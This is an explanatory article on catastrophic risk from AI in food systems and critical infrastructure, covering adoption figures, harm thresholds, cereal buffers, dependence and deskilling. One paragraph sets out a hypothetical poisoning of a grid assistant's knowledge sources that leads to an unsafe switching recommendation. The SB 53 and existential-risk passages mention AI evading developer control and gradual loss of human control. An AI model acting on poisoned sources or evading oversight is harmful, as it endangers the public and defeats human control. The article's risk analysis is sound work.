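# Catastrophic Risk from AI in Agriculture and Critical Sectors

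## How AI is used in food systems and other critical sectors

Artificial intelligence (AI) is increasingly used to produce and supply food. Farmers use it to plan planting and milk cows, food companies use it to sort and order goods, and traders use it to price grain. Power companies, water utilities, hospitals and banks run similar systems. The spread of this software has led researchers to ask whether a fault in it, or an attack on it, could cause harm on a very large scale. AI is not known to have caused a catastrophe in any of these sectors, so much of the research relies on smaller incidents, tests and argument.

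A critical sector is one whose long interruption would endanger lives or basic services. Most lists include power, water, health care, transport, communications and finance, but they differ on food. The United States government has long included food and agriculture. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security from the Australian research agency CSIRO, uses energy, water, transportation, communications, healthcare and financial services as its representative sectors and leaves food out. Its definition would include food, since it covers systems whose failure would seriously damage public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. The food sector also has less clear boundaries than electricity. A power grid has an operator and a control room, whereas a country's food passes through thousands of farms, hauliers, processors and shops, nearly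 all of which depend on electricity, water and payment systems.

### Basic technical terms

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. To build one that recognises leaf blight, developers collect thousands of leaf photographs with labels such as "blight" and "healthy". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model can classify new photographs. The same method can produce a crop forecast from records of past weather and harvests. Most AI on farms is of this kind.

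A language model is a machine-learning model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. ChatGPT and Gemini are products of this type. Many surveys use the broader term "generative AI", which covers models that produce text, images or other content.

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. If a farmer needs fertiliser, a chatbot can draft an order for the farmer to send. An agent with the right access could check the stock record, compare suppliers' prices, place the order and enter the cost in the accounts.

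Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and invoices. Small industrial computers called controllers do much of this work, each switching or regulating a device such as a pump, valve or freezer. A typical controller contains no AI and follows a fixed rule, such as starting the compressor when a cold room gets warmer than four degrees. AI is involved when a model's output changes the rule or a setting, such as the target temperature.

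### From seed to shop

Maize is a useful example of how AI is used along a food supply chain, because part of the harvest is fed to dairy cows and reaches shops as milk. The chain begins with plant breeders, who grow many candidate plants and must measure the height, leaf area and health of each. Image-recognition models can take these measurements from drone photographs. Growers then need forecasts before and during the season. Some weather models now learn from past weather records instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and yield models combine weather, soil data and satellite images to estimate the harvest.

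Growers also need advice on what to plant, when to spray and how much fertiliser to apply. In many countries this advice comes from extension services, whose agents visit farms and may each cover thousands of them. *AI & Global Food Security*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Farmer.Chat, a chatbot that the organisation Digital Green offers to supplement these services. Farmers can send it a question or a picture and get guidance that draws on local data, including input costs and the prices farms receive for their produce.

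Automatic steering uses satellite positioning to keep a tractor or harvester on its line. Variable-rate equipment changes the amount of seed or fertiliser as the machine crosses the field, usually according to a map. Neither of these requires machine learning, but a sprayer does if it uses a camera to recognise weeds and opens individual nozzles above them.

AI is also used in dairy farming. One farm in Point Reyes Station, California, pictured in Claims Journal's *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says* (2026), uses seven autonomous milking robots with an AI system to milk and evaluate its cows. Collars and ear tags can record how much an animal moves and eats, and a model can use this data to flag animals that may be ill. An OECD chapter on AI in agriculture covers three farm uses in detail: robots, predictive analytics, and the monitoring of crops, soil and livestock.

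AI also has uses beyond the farm. Optical sorters photograph kernels as they fall and blow the mouldy ones aside with jets of air. In cold stores, software can shift cooling to hours when electricity is cheap while keeping the temperature within a safe range. A supermarket's ordering system predicts how many cartons of milk each shop will sell and can send the order to the depot without a person's approval. Grain merchants and investment funds trade maize using programs that predict prices from harvest estimates, weather and news.

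### Four roles

All these applications, in food and elsewhere, fall into four roles based on what happens to the system's output, which determines how an error would reach the physical world.

| Role | What happens to the output | Example in food | Example in another sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | It serves as an estimate for planning | Expected maize harvest in a region | Tomorrow's electricity demand on a power grid |
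| Advising a person | A person accepts or rejects a recommendation | A chatbot suggests a fertiliser dose | Software marks a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist |
| Controlling equipment | It changes the setting of a machine | A camera sprayer opens a nozzle over a weed | A program adjusts pump speeds in a water network |
| Acting as an agent | It sets off a series of steps in other software | An agent compares suppliers and orders fertiliser | A bank's agent looks into a disputed payment and refunds it |

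An AI model's role depends on how it is used. A demand forecast on a planner's screen is only an estimate, and an experienced planner may notice that it looks wrong. If a grid company feeds the same forecast straight into a program that starts and stops generators, an error can affect the grid before anyone checks the forecast.

In practice, there can also be little difference between an AI system that advises and one that controls. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that runs a high-voltage grid and gives its staff an AI assistant for sorting incidents, planning maintenance and supporting decisions. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe, and an operator who is short of time and weary of alarms accepts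 it. The scenario suggests that human review doesn't make every such system harmless, because it protects only to the extent that the reviewer has a chance to check the recommendation.

### How many farms use AI

Estimates of AI use on farms range from under 5 percent to almost half, mostly because the surveys cover different groups and use different questions. The most direct official figure comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), in which 4.5 percent of businesses in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months. The rate was 19.2 percent for all businesses and 40.4 percent for finance and insurance. Agriculture had the lowest rate of any industry, though it had risen quickly from 1.8 percent a year earlier (Statistics Canada, 2025). The sample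 includes only establishments with employees, so it excludes family farms without hired staff. HRD's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year* reports on a separate Canadian survey of workers, in which 6 percent of those in agriculture had used generative AI at work, compared with 52 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

Private surveys give higher numbers. Claims Journal reports that the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 5,500 farmers between April and June 2026 and concluded that 17 percent of the world's farmers use generative AI for farm-related tasks, though the survey covered only ten countries. The highest figure comes from a poll of 166 producers by the marketing firm MorganMyers and the research company Ag Access, which The AZB's *AI Farming* summarises. In that poll, 48 percent said they use AI at least weekly. The sample is small, and using ChatGPT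 to edit a letter counts as AI use. Personal research and drafting was the main use for 49 percent, and only 24 percent said they trust AI recommendations for the farm fully or somewhat. The Canadian figure is the better guide to AI use in production itself, but the polls suggest that many more farmers now consult a chatbot for some purpose.

*Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), from the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA), found that 22 percent of farms used precision agriculture practices in 2025, down from 27 percent in 2023. The question lists satellite guidance, yield monitoring, variable-rate application, drones, electronic tagging, precision feeding and robotic milking, so it counts farms that use electronic ear tags but not farms that only use a chatbot. USDA gives no reason for the fall. Farmers had been cutting their spending, but that would not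 remove guidance systems already installed on tractors. Some of the state declines also look too large to be real, such as New Jersey's drop from 27 to 9 percent in two years and Tennessee's from 31 to 12. Sampling noise may explain part of the fall. A later USDA survey on conservation practices points to higher use of at least one technique. USDA contacted about 11,900 producers for it in early 2026, and *CEAP Highlights 2025* reports that 28 percent of respondents used variable-rate technology.

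### Large farms and smallholders

In the United States, use of precision agriculture rises steeply with farm size, which national averages don't show. The data come from *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lim, McFadden and colleagues, 2024). Farmers used automatic steering on 70 percent of large-scale crop farms and 52 percent of midsize farms in 2023, according to USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. AgriNews (2025) puts the figure at 9 percent for small farms, those with a gross cash income below $350,000 a year. Farmers used yield monitors and yield or soil maps on 68 percent of large-scale crop farms and 13 percent of small ones.

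When assessing the risk of large-scale harm, the share of food produced with a technology is a better measure than the share of farms using it. All Ag News' *Small Farms Dominate In Number, Not Production Value* reports that in 2024 large-scale family farms made up 5 percent of American farms and produced half of the country's agricultural value, while small family farms made up 86 percent and produced 17 percent. In an earlier webinar, USDA researchers reported that farmers used automated guidance on well over half of the planted area of each of six crops. A survey can therefore find that most farms don't use a technology even when much of the harvest already relies on it.

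Europe follows the same pattern but uses fewer machines. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed 1,444 farmers in nine member states in 2024 and found that they widely used general software, that costly crop and livestock technology was much less common, and that adoption was higher on larger farms. Many farms lack the internet access that most AI services need. About 43 percent of EU farms had internet access in 2023, and about 11 percent used a digital platform to manage the farm, according to figures from the EU statistics office in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among weakest EU states for farm digitalisation* (2026). In France, about 60 percent used such a platform.

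Much less is certain about smallholders' use of AI. Smallholder farms, which include those under two hectares, make up 84 percent of the world's more than 600 million farms and grow about a third of its food, according to CSIS. CSIS lists poor electricity supply, upfront cost, low digital literacy and uneven access to phones as obstacles to AI use. It does not estimate how many smallholders use AI, and the North American and European surveys cannot provide that figure.

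The surveys also provide little information about the role AI plays on a farm. They count a farm that once asked a chatbot about blight the same way as a farm that uses a model to run its irrigation. Statistics Canada comes closest to providing a breakdown. Among businesses that use AI, across all industries, it found that the share with "decision making systems based on AI" rose from 5.7 to 13.7 percent in a year. Multiplying by the share of businesses that use AI gives a rise from roughly 0.7 to 2.6 percent of all businesses. This category does not separate decisions that a person confirms from decisions that take effect automatically. The farm surveys also cover only activity on farms, so they omit AI used in sorting, cold storage, ordering and commodity trading.

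### The research literature

Research on large-scale risk from these uses is recent. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) brought together work on AI, ecology and systemic risk, meaning risk that arises from the connections within a complex system. The researchers used a commercial database to map 1,114 companies that develop AI, sensors and robotics for farming, forestry and aquaculture, and found that agriculture was the most prominent of these sectors. They described four possible risks: biased models that misdirect resources, unequal access to the benefits, cascading failures, and efficiency gains that reduce resilience. The article identifies research questions and does not estimate how likely these risks are.

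Work on agriculture alone followed in 2022 and divided the risks into three classes. The first is data risks, which arise earliest in the life of a system. If the training data favour wheat and maize over cassava, or neglect farms that mix trees with pasture, the neglected farmers may get poor advice. The second is narrow optimisation, which covers models that maximise one goal, such as yield, while harming the soil or the people who work it, and technology that benefits some farms and bypasses others. The third is deployment at scale, which covers the risks of having a few shared platforms serve very large areas of cropland.

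The review by Thapa and colleagues covers frontier AI, their term for large general-purpose systems, including language models and agents. They sorted 226 sources by five aspects of security risk, including the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders and the capacity of organisations to respond to failures. A source could count under more than one aspect. The review counted 157 sources on the abilities of attackers and defenders but only 23 on the spread of failures from one system to another, a shortage it attributes to the difficulty of observing such events. The farm studies of 2021 and 2022 predate the wide use of language-model agents, so there has so far been little overlap between research on food and research on agents.

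## What counts as a catastrophe, and the argument that AI could cause one

Whether AI in farming or power supply could cause a catastrophe depends first on how much harm the word covers. Lawmakers and researchers use it for events ranging from fifty deaths in one accident to human extinction, so a claim about catastrophe means little without a threshold.

### Thresholds in use

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, sets a low threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislators chose these figures, and an earlier version of the bill set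 the bar at more than 100 people, according to a September 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Amendments had by then halved that number and left the dollar figure unchanged.

The law also limits the causes that count. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault. It must also be a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, vastly more than a typical crop model needs. A faulty irrigation model that killed $2 billion worth of almond trees would do twice the damage the law requires, but the law would still not apply. The law's figures are a convenient low bar for critical sectors, but its list of causes leaves out most of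 the failures that matter there.

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, meaning threats to people across much of the world, use a much higher threshold. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that ten million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify, but ten thousand deaths or $10 billion would not. A 2016 report from the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people.

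*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats three further outcomes as existential. Extinction means no humans remain alive. Irreversible collapse means people survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people lose meaningful influence over the future, with no realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. The paper's test is whether recovery remains possible, so it sets no numerical threshold. Two disasters with the same death toll could therefore be classified differently if only one left survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild.

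Sienicki and Sienicki write the chance of reaching one of these outcomes through a catastrophe as p(1 − Q), where p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after it. With invented values of 2 percent for p and 95 percent for Q, the result is 0.1 percent. A separate term covers outcomes that arrive without such a catastrophe, such as through a gradual loss of human control. The paper is conceptual and estimates none of these quantities, but the formula shows that evidence about p can't be used to estimate Q.

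The power crisis in Texas in February 2021 shows how far apart the thresholds are, though AI is not known to have played any part in it. A winter storm froze gas wells and power plants, and millions of homes lost electricity, some for several days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion. The death toll alone was almost five times California's threshold. But the threshold of ten million deaths is about 40,000 times higher than that toll, and the state recovered.

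### The argument in five premises

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe in a critical sector has five premises, at least where the failure is sudden:

1. The sector comes to depend on AI, so that it cannot keep up some vital function without it.
2. Many AI systems fail at once, or one failure spreads to others.
3. Nobody stops the failure in time.
4. The function stays lost for longer than stocks, reserves and backup can cover.
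5. The shortage causes harm above the stated threshold.

Suppose that most dairy farms in a region use milking robots that rely on one company's online service. A faulty update stops all the robots, and the company needs three days to fix it. The farms have no other milking equipment, and cows need milking at least daily, so many animals fall ill and the milk is lost. The first four premises hold here, but the fifth does not, because shops can bring in milk from elsewhere and customers can do without it for a while. The outage would be a disaster for the farmers and their cows, and the financial losses could be large, but it would cause far fewer than 50 human deaths.

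Each premise needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a longer chain, from a hazard through its spread and failed intervention to failed recovery, and they likewise note that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole. An argument can seem plausible at every step and still describe an unlikely event, because the chance that all five premises hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these chances is 90 percent, the chance of all five is 59 percent, and at 50 percent each it falls to about 3 percent. But the premises influence one another. A sector that depends heavily on AI may have lost the staff who could have spotted the fault or run the plant by hand, so the first premise can make the third and fourth more likely.

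Surveys of AI use are weak evidence for the first premise, because a farmer who consults a chatbot every week may manage well without it. A trial in which operators switch the system off would provide better evidence. Data on how many operators share a supplier or a model would help test the second premise, and data on how quickly staff caught earlier faults would help test the third. The last two premises don't require evidence about AI, because a grain store lasts equally long whether a drought or a software fault caused the shortage.

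### Buffer time against restoration time

The fourth premise depends on how buffer time compares with restoration time. Buffer time is how long stocks, reserves or backup can cover a lost function. Restoration time is how long it takes to restore that function or run it another way. If a cold store stays cold enough for 24 hours after its controllers fail, the food will survive a ten-hour repair, but a three-day repair would leave the store too warm for two days and the food would spoil.

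The number of years a buffer lasts is the stock divided by the amount missing each year, so losing half of a supply instead of all of it doubles the time.

Cereals are the best food for working this out because they provide a large share of the world's calories and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) regularly publishes estimates of harvests and stocks. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) put the ratio of world cereal stocks to yearly use at 32.4 percent in its November brief. In December, FAO (2026) forecast a 2026 harvest of 3,000 million tonnes and use of 2,974 million tonnes in the 2026/27 season. Habertürk's *Küresel gıda fiyatları kasımda üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*, a Turkish news report on the same forecast, puts expected stocks at the end of that season at a record 979.9 million tonnes. That would cover the world's use of cereals for food, animal feed and industry for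 about 120 days if no new grain arrived.

The table shows how various losses would affect those stocks, assuming that a normal harvest roughly matches use, nobody cuts back, and every tonne in store is available to whoever needs it.

| Share of world harvest lost | Missing grain per year (million tonnes) | Share of stocks used in one year | How long stocks would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 150 | 15 percent | 6.5 years |
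| 10 percent | 300 | 31 percent | 3.3 years |
| 20 percent | 600 | 61 percent | 1.6 years |
| 40 percent | 1,200 | More than all | 10 months |
| 100 percent | 3,000 | More than all | 4 months |

The restoration time for a harvest is long because a farmer who loses one must usually wait for the next growing season. Growers in the other hemisphere can plant about six months later but can make up only part of a large loss. If the restoration time is one year, world stocks would cover a loss of up to about a third of the harvest. A single 10 percent loss would leave about 680 million tonnes in stock, or 23 percent of yearly use. Three such years in a row would leave enough for about ten days.

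The grain fed to animals is a second buffer. The FAO forecasts that 15 percent of the coarse grains (mainly maize, barley and sorghum) used in 2025/26 will go to food and 59 percent to animal feed. If farmers reduced their herds, much of that feed could go to people instead, but this would take time and money and would not happen automatically.

### Why hunger can follow while stocks last

The table's weakest assumption is that grain can reach whoever needs it. FAO forecast world coarse-grain stocks at 23.6 percent of use for 2025/26, but the major exporters' stocks at only 12.9 percent of their domestic use and exports combined. Much of the remaining stock is in countries that would keep it for themselves. If imports stop, a country that imports most of its wheat and stores two months' supply would run short after about two months, however large world stocks are.

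The current record partly reflects this problem. FAO (2026) attributes most of the rise in cereal stocks to wheat that has piled up in Russia and Ukraine, where export disruptions are limiting shipments. The stocks-to-use ratio counts that wheat in full, although foreign buyers can't easily get it. Trade is also small compared with stocks. FAO expects countries to trade 508 million tonnes of cereals in 2026/27, so losing 10 percent of the world harvest would equal nearly three-fifths of that trade. If the loss fell mainly on exporters, importing countries could face severe shortages while world stocks still looked ample.

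Food prices can rise sharply without a harvest failure. World cereal production increased in 2007 but still fell short of demand, so countries drew heavily on their stocks. FAO (2008) forecast in April that the stocks-to-use ratio would fall to 18.8 percent, the lowest in three decades. India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and the price of Thai rice more than doubled within months. By October, FAO's *Crop Prospects and Food Situation* (2008) listed 36 countries in crisis that needed outside help, although war and drought also contributed in many of them. FAO first estimated that the number of hungry people had risen by 75 million, then changed its methods in 2012 and found a much smaller effect. The number of deaths caused by the price rise is uncertain.

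Ample stocks don't prevent price spikes either. The ratio was 30.9 percent in the 2021–22 season, according to World Grain's *FAO lowers grain endings stocks forecast*, but FAO's food price index reached a record in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026) reports that the index was 17.6 percent below that peak in November 2026. If food prices double, a household that was spending half its income on food needs all of it to buy the same amount, even if the local warehouse is full. FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero Cullen, warned in December that cereal markets "remain highly vulnerable to further shocks".

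### How large a failure would have to be

Several studies describe food shocks worse than those of 2008 and 2022. None of the studies is about AI, but they help show how large an AI failure would have to be to count as a catastrophe.

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published *Food System Shock*, a scenario in which floods, drought and crop disease strike several producing regions in one year. The world loses 10 percent of its maize, 11 percent of its soybeans, and 7 percent each of its wheat and rice. Governments restrict exports, and riots break out in several countries. Prices of wheat, maize and soybeans reach four times their level around the year 2000, and rice rises even more. Food already cost much more in 2015 than in 2000, so the rise from 2015 prices is smaller. The scenario is based on expert judgement and is not a forecast. Replacing the lost cereals would use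 up less than a third of today's stocks, so most of the harm in the scenario comes from prices and export bans, which the table above leaves out.

Climate research suggests that bad harvests in several regions at once will become more common. Gaupp and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the chance of simultaneous maize failures in the main producing regions would rise from 6 percent in the historical climate to 40 percent with 1.5 degrees of global warming and 54 percent with 2 degrees. A failure in this study means poor growing conditions, so the fields still produce some maize.

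The loss of industry would be much worse. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) models a worldwide loss of electricity so severe that factories stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. It estimates that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers rationed existing supplies, and by 35 to 48 percent once those ran out. After the larger losses, today's cereal stocks would last 8 to 11 months, and restoring industry could take years. Backup foods might fill part of the gap, but the event could plausibly pass the threshold of ten million deaths.

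To cause even the maize loss in the Lloyd's scenario, farms growing half the world's maize would have to follow AI advice that cut their yields by a fifth in one season. No survey suggests that AI advice has anything close to that influence today. Automatic steering is used on more than half the area of several American crops, but a driver can take the wheel when it fails. A long power failure looks like a more direct route to a very large food loss, but it would have to last for months and affect many countries, which would be far worse than anything Texas experienced.

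### Three test cases

The first test case is a one-day national outage of cards, bank transfers and cash machines. Most households have enough food at home, and some shops accept cash or give credit, so few people would go without essentials. A country that produces $3.65 trillion a year produces $10 billion a day. If all business stopped for the day and customers made nine-tenths of their missed purchases later, the loss would be about $1 billion. That is close to California's threshold, but the law counts damage to property, and delayed or lost sales may not qualify. The outage falls far short of the higher thresholds. A two-week outage would be much more dangerous, because wages and wholesale food orders depend on the same payment systems.

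In the second case, one region loses power for a week. A closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days. Many water towers hold roughly a day's supply, and hospital generators often have fuel for only a few days. The outage outlasts all of these, so some deaths are likely, and the Texas crisis suggests that the total could pass 50. Ten million deaths is unrealistic because the rest of the country can send fuel, food and repair crews. That help shrinks as the affected area grows, so a failure that hits ten regions at once could do more than ten times as much harm.

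The third case is a slow decline in soil fertility. Suppose farmers around the world follow AI advice that raises short-term profit but wears out the soil, so that cereal yields fall by 1 percent a year for ten years. By the tenth year, the harvest is almost 10 percent smaller. The total loss over the decade is about 1,600 million tonnes of grain, worth about $400 billion at $250 a tonne. If nobody responded, today's stocks would run out in the eighth year. The loss is well below $10 trillion but hundreds of times California's figure. California's law still would not cover it, because the law requires a single incident.

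In practice farmers would respond by using more fertiliser or ploughing more land, which could hide the decline while making it more expensive to reverse. The decline would also be hard to notice at first, because weather routinely changes yields by more than 1 percent from year to year. Soil can take decades to recover, so the restoration time could be many times longer than the buffer. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes harms of this general type, which build up as AI becomes part of economic and physical systems and which may be irreversible. It draws on a literature review and six interviews, and does not estimate how likely such harms are.

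## Dependence: when a sector can no longer work without AI

A function depends on an AI system if people cannot keep the function going without that system for as long as it takes to restore or replace it. People can use AI heavily without depending on it in this sense. A farmer who plans spraying around an AI forecast does not depend on it if the earlier method, such as checking the public forecast and walking round the field, still works. The AI forecast is then a convenience, and without it the farmer would lose some time and perhaps a little money.

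Trust is also different from dependence. A farmer may distrust a milking robot and check its records every evening, but still depend on it because there is no other way to milk 180 cows. Another may believe everything a chatbot says about blight without depending on it, because a neighbour knows as much. A switch-off trial can rule out dependence only if it lasts as long as the system would probably take to restore. The result can vary with the season, since a maize grower needs a grain dryer for a few weeks in autumn but not in May.

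### How dependence develops

A sector can come to depend on AI through a series of money-saving decisions, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a water utility has four operators on its night shift, who together can visit 40 pumping stations before morning. Software that adjusts the pumps leaves most of the operators with little to do, so the utility cuts the shift to one. The saving appears in the next month's accounts, but the smaller shift causes no trouble until a night when the software fails, when 40 stations need a visit and the one operator can reach only ten. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure, expect AI to displace workers gradually and to leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

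The remaining staff also get less practice, and fewer newcomers learn the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls one form of this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect a machine to take over a task, firms spend less on training for it and workers choose other careers, so the skill can become scarce before the automation is ready. Staff cuts are then harder to undo, because a utility can rehire an experienced operator in weeks, but a new one needs much longer to learn the network.

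Organizations also tend to get rid of their old equipment, because it takes up space and needs maintenance. A dairy that buys milking robots may sell the equipment from its milking parlour, the room where workers attach milking machines to one row of cows at a time.

Supplier lock-in makes the new equipment harder to repair or replace. The supplier may control the diagnostic software, the spare parts and the format of the farm's records. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere in January 2025, alleging that it withholds its full repair software from farmers and independent mechanics and so pushes repairs to its own dealers. Deere rejects the claim. If only dealers can make a repair, the number of technicians they employ limits how quickly a region's farms can recover.

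Farmers may also redesign their work around precision that people can't match. Peanuts grow underground, so the machine that digs them up has to follow the planted row closely, even where leaves hide it. Griffin, Thompson and Porter, writing for the University of Georgia's extension service, put the yield loss at 11 percent when peanuts are planted without a satellite correction service accurate to less than an inch. A driver can still plant the field by eye, but part of the crop will stay in the ground at harvest.

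### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The best-known measurement of skill after the introduction of AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish clinics performed without the tool. The clinics introduced it in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures without AI in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

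The comparison was not randomised. The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men, though adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures nearly doubled. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can affect how much they find.

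The procedures with AI add another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, compared with 28.4 percent of procedures before the tool arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials found that such tools raise detection. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the later detection rates both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have become less attentive, and the tool made up for only part of the loss. The study cannot separate these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study.

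A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among less experienced doctors the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, but the gain that remained after AI was removed almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. Some of these doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

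The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may recover any lost skill once the tool is gone. That would be reassuring about permanent damage but less reassuring about outages, because an operator has to take over on the first day. The Norwegian averages cover many procedures per doctor, so a short dip might not show up in them. Even the full Polish decline would not be dependence in the strict sense, because the clinics could still perform colonoscopies without AI, though less well.

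### A solar storm during planting

In May 2024, a solar storm showed what can happen when farms suddenly lose a technology they rely on, in this case satellite guidance rather than AI. The storm disturbed satellite positioning from 10 to 12 May, when many American farmers were planting maize. Farmers told researchers that their tractors had veered 10 to 20 metres off course or lost their position completely, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*. The outage lasted at least four hours, and Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025) reports up to two days in some regions.

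The effect of the GPS outage depended on the equipment farmers had kept. Older planters carry row markers, arms that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. The agricultural economist Terry Griffin explains in farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (2024) that satellite guidance made the markers unnecessary, which let manufacturers build much wider planters without them. Farm Progress reports that farmers who used mechanical markers were unaffected. Some others steered by sight, while a Nebraska farmer told 404 Media (*Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*) that all the tractors were standing at the ends of the fields. One chain of dealers warned that crops planted during the disturbance would cause trouble at harvest, because satellite guidance would steer machines off the actual rows.

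Griffin's figures show how a short stoppage during planting can cause a loss. Maize planted in Illinois around 10 May reaches about 95 percent of its maximum yield, compared with 85 percent if planted at the end of the month. If the maximum is 200 bushels an acre and the price is $4.50 a bushel, the delay costs $90 an acre. A 12-row planter covers about 20 acres an hour, so a four-hour stop leaves 80 acres unplanted. If the farmer can't plant them until the end of May, the loss is $7,200. A farmer with a bigger planter than the farm needs could catch up the next day and lose almost nothing.

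Griffin's *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn* estimated that the whole storm caused losses of $12,000 to $17,000 per farm and $53 million to $1.29 billion across 12 Midwestern states. These estimates come from a model rather than farm accounts. The total varies so much because Griffin used different assumptions about how many farms used vulnerable correction services and how large their planters were. The often-repeated $500 million figure was an initial estimate for the whole country.

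AI may reduce farms' dependence on satellite signals. Developers are working on machines that steer by camera, partly so that the machines can keep working when those signals fail. But a farm that then removed its satellite receivers would depend on the vision system instead.

### Working by hand after a cyberattack

Two attacks on American food companies tested whether staff could work without their usual software. AI is not known to have played a part in either. NEW Cooperative, an Iowa farm cooperative that stores grain and supplies feed, took its systems offline after a ransomware attack in September 2021, as the harvest was starting. In leaked messages, its negotiators told the attackers that its software managed feeding schedules for 11 million animals and that about 40 percent of American grain production ran on it. They had good reason to stress the danger because they wanted the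 systems released. Staff found other ways to take in grain and send out feed, and no shortage on that scale followed.

United Natural Foods (UNFI), a wholesaler and the main supplier of the Whole Foods supermarket chain, had a longer outage in June 2025. It shut down its systems after discovering an intrusion and took about three weeks to restore ordering and invoicing. Meanwhile, staff used workarounds to ship what they could, but some shops had empty shelves. The company later estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. UNFI sells about $32 billion of goods a year, or roughly $1.8 billion in three weeks, so it lost about a fifth of its normal sales over that time.

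Both companies had warehouses full of goods and staff who knew the customers. Software that also decides how much to buy could be harder to work without, particularly if the company no longer employs experienced buyers. A clerk could repeat last week's milk order without much trouble, but last week's order would be a poor guide to how many turkeys to buy before Thanksgiving.

### A robotic dairy without its robots

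A hypothetical dairy farm shows how much work a single machine can do. The farm has 180 cows and three milking robots, all of which stop at six in the morning. The numbers are illustrative, but the tasks described below are typical.

| Task | What happens if it waits beyond 12 hours | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Milk the cows | Udders become painful and more prone to infection | Workers who know how to use portable milking units |
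| Keep milk from treated cows apart | Antibiotic residues can spoil a whole tanker load | Anyone with a current treatment list kept outside the robots' software |
| Cool the milk and wash the equipment | Milk spoils and bacteria build up | Someone who knows the manual controls |
| Give the feed that the robots normally dispense | High-yielding cows miss part of their ration | Any farm worker with the feed list |
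| Check for illness and calving | A sick cow may go without help | An experienced stockperson |

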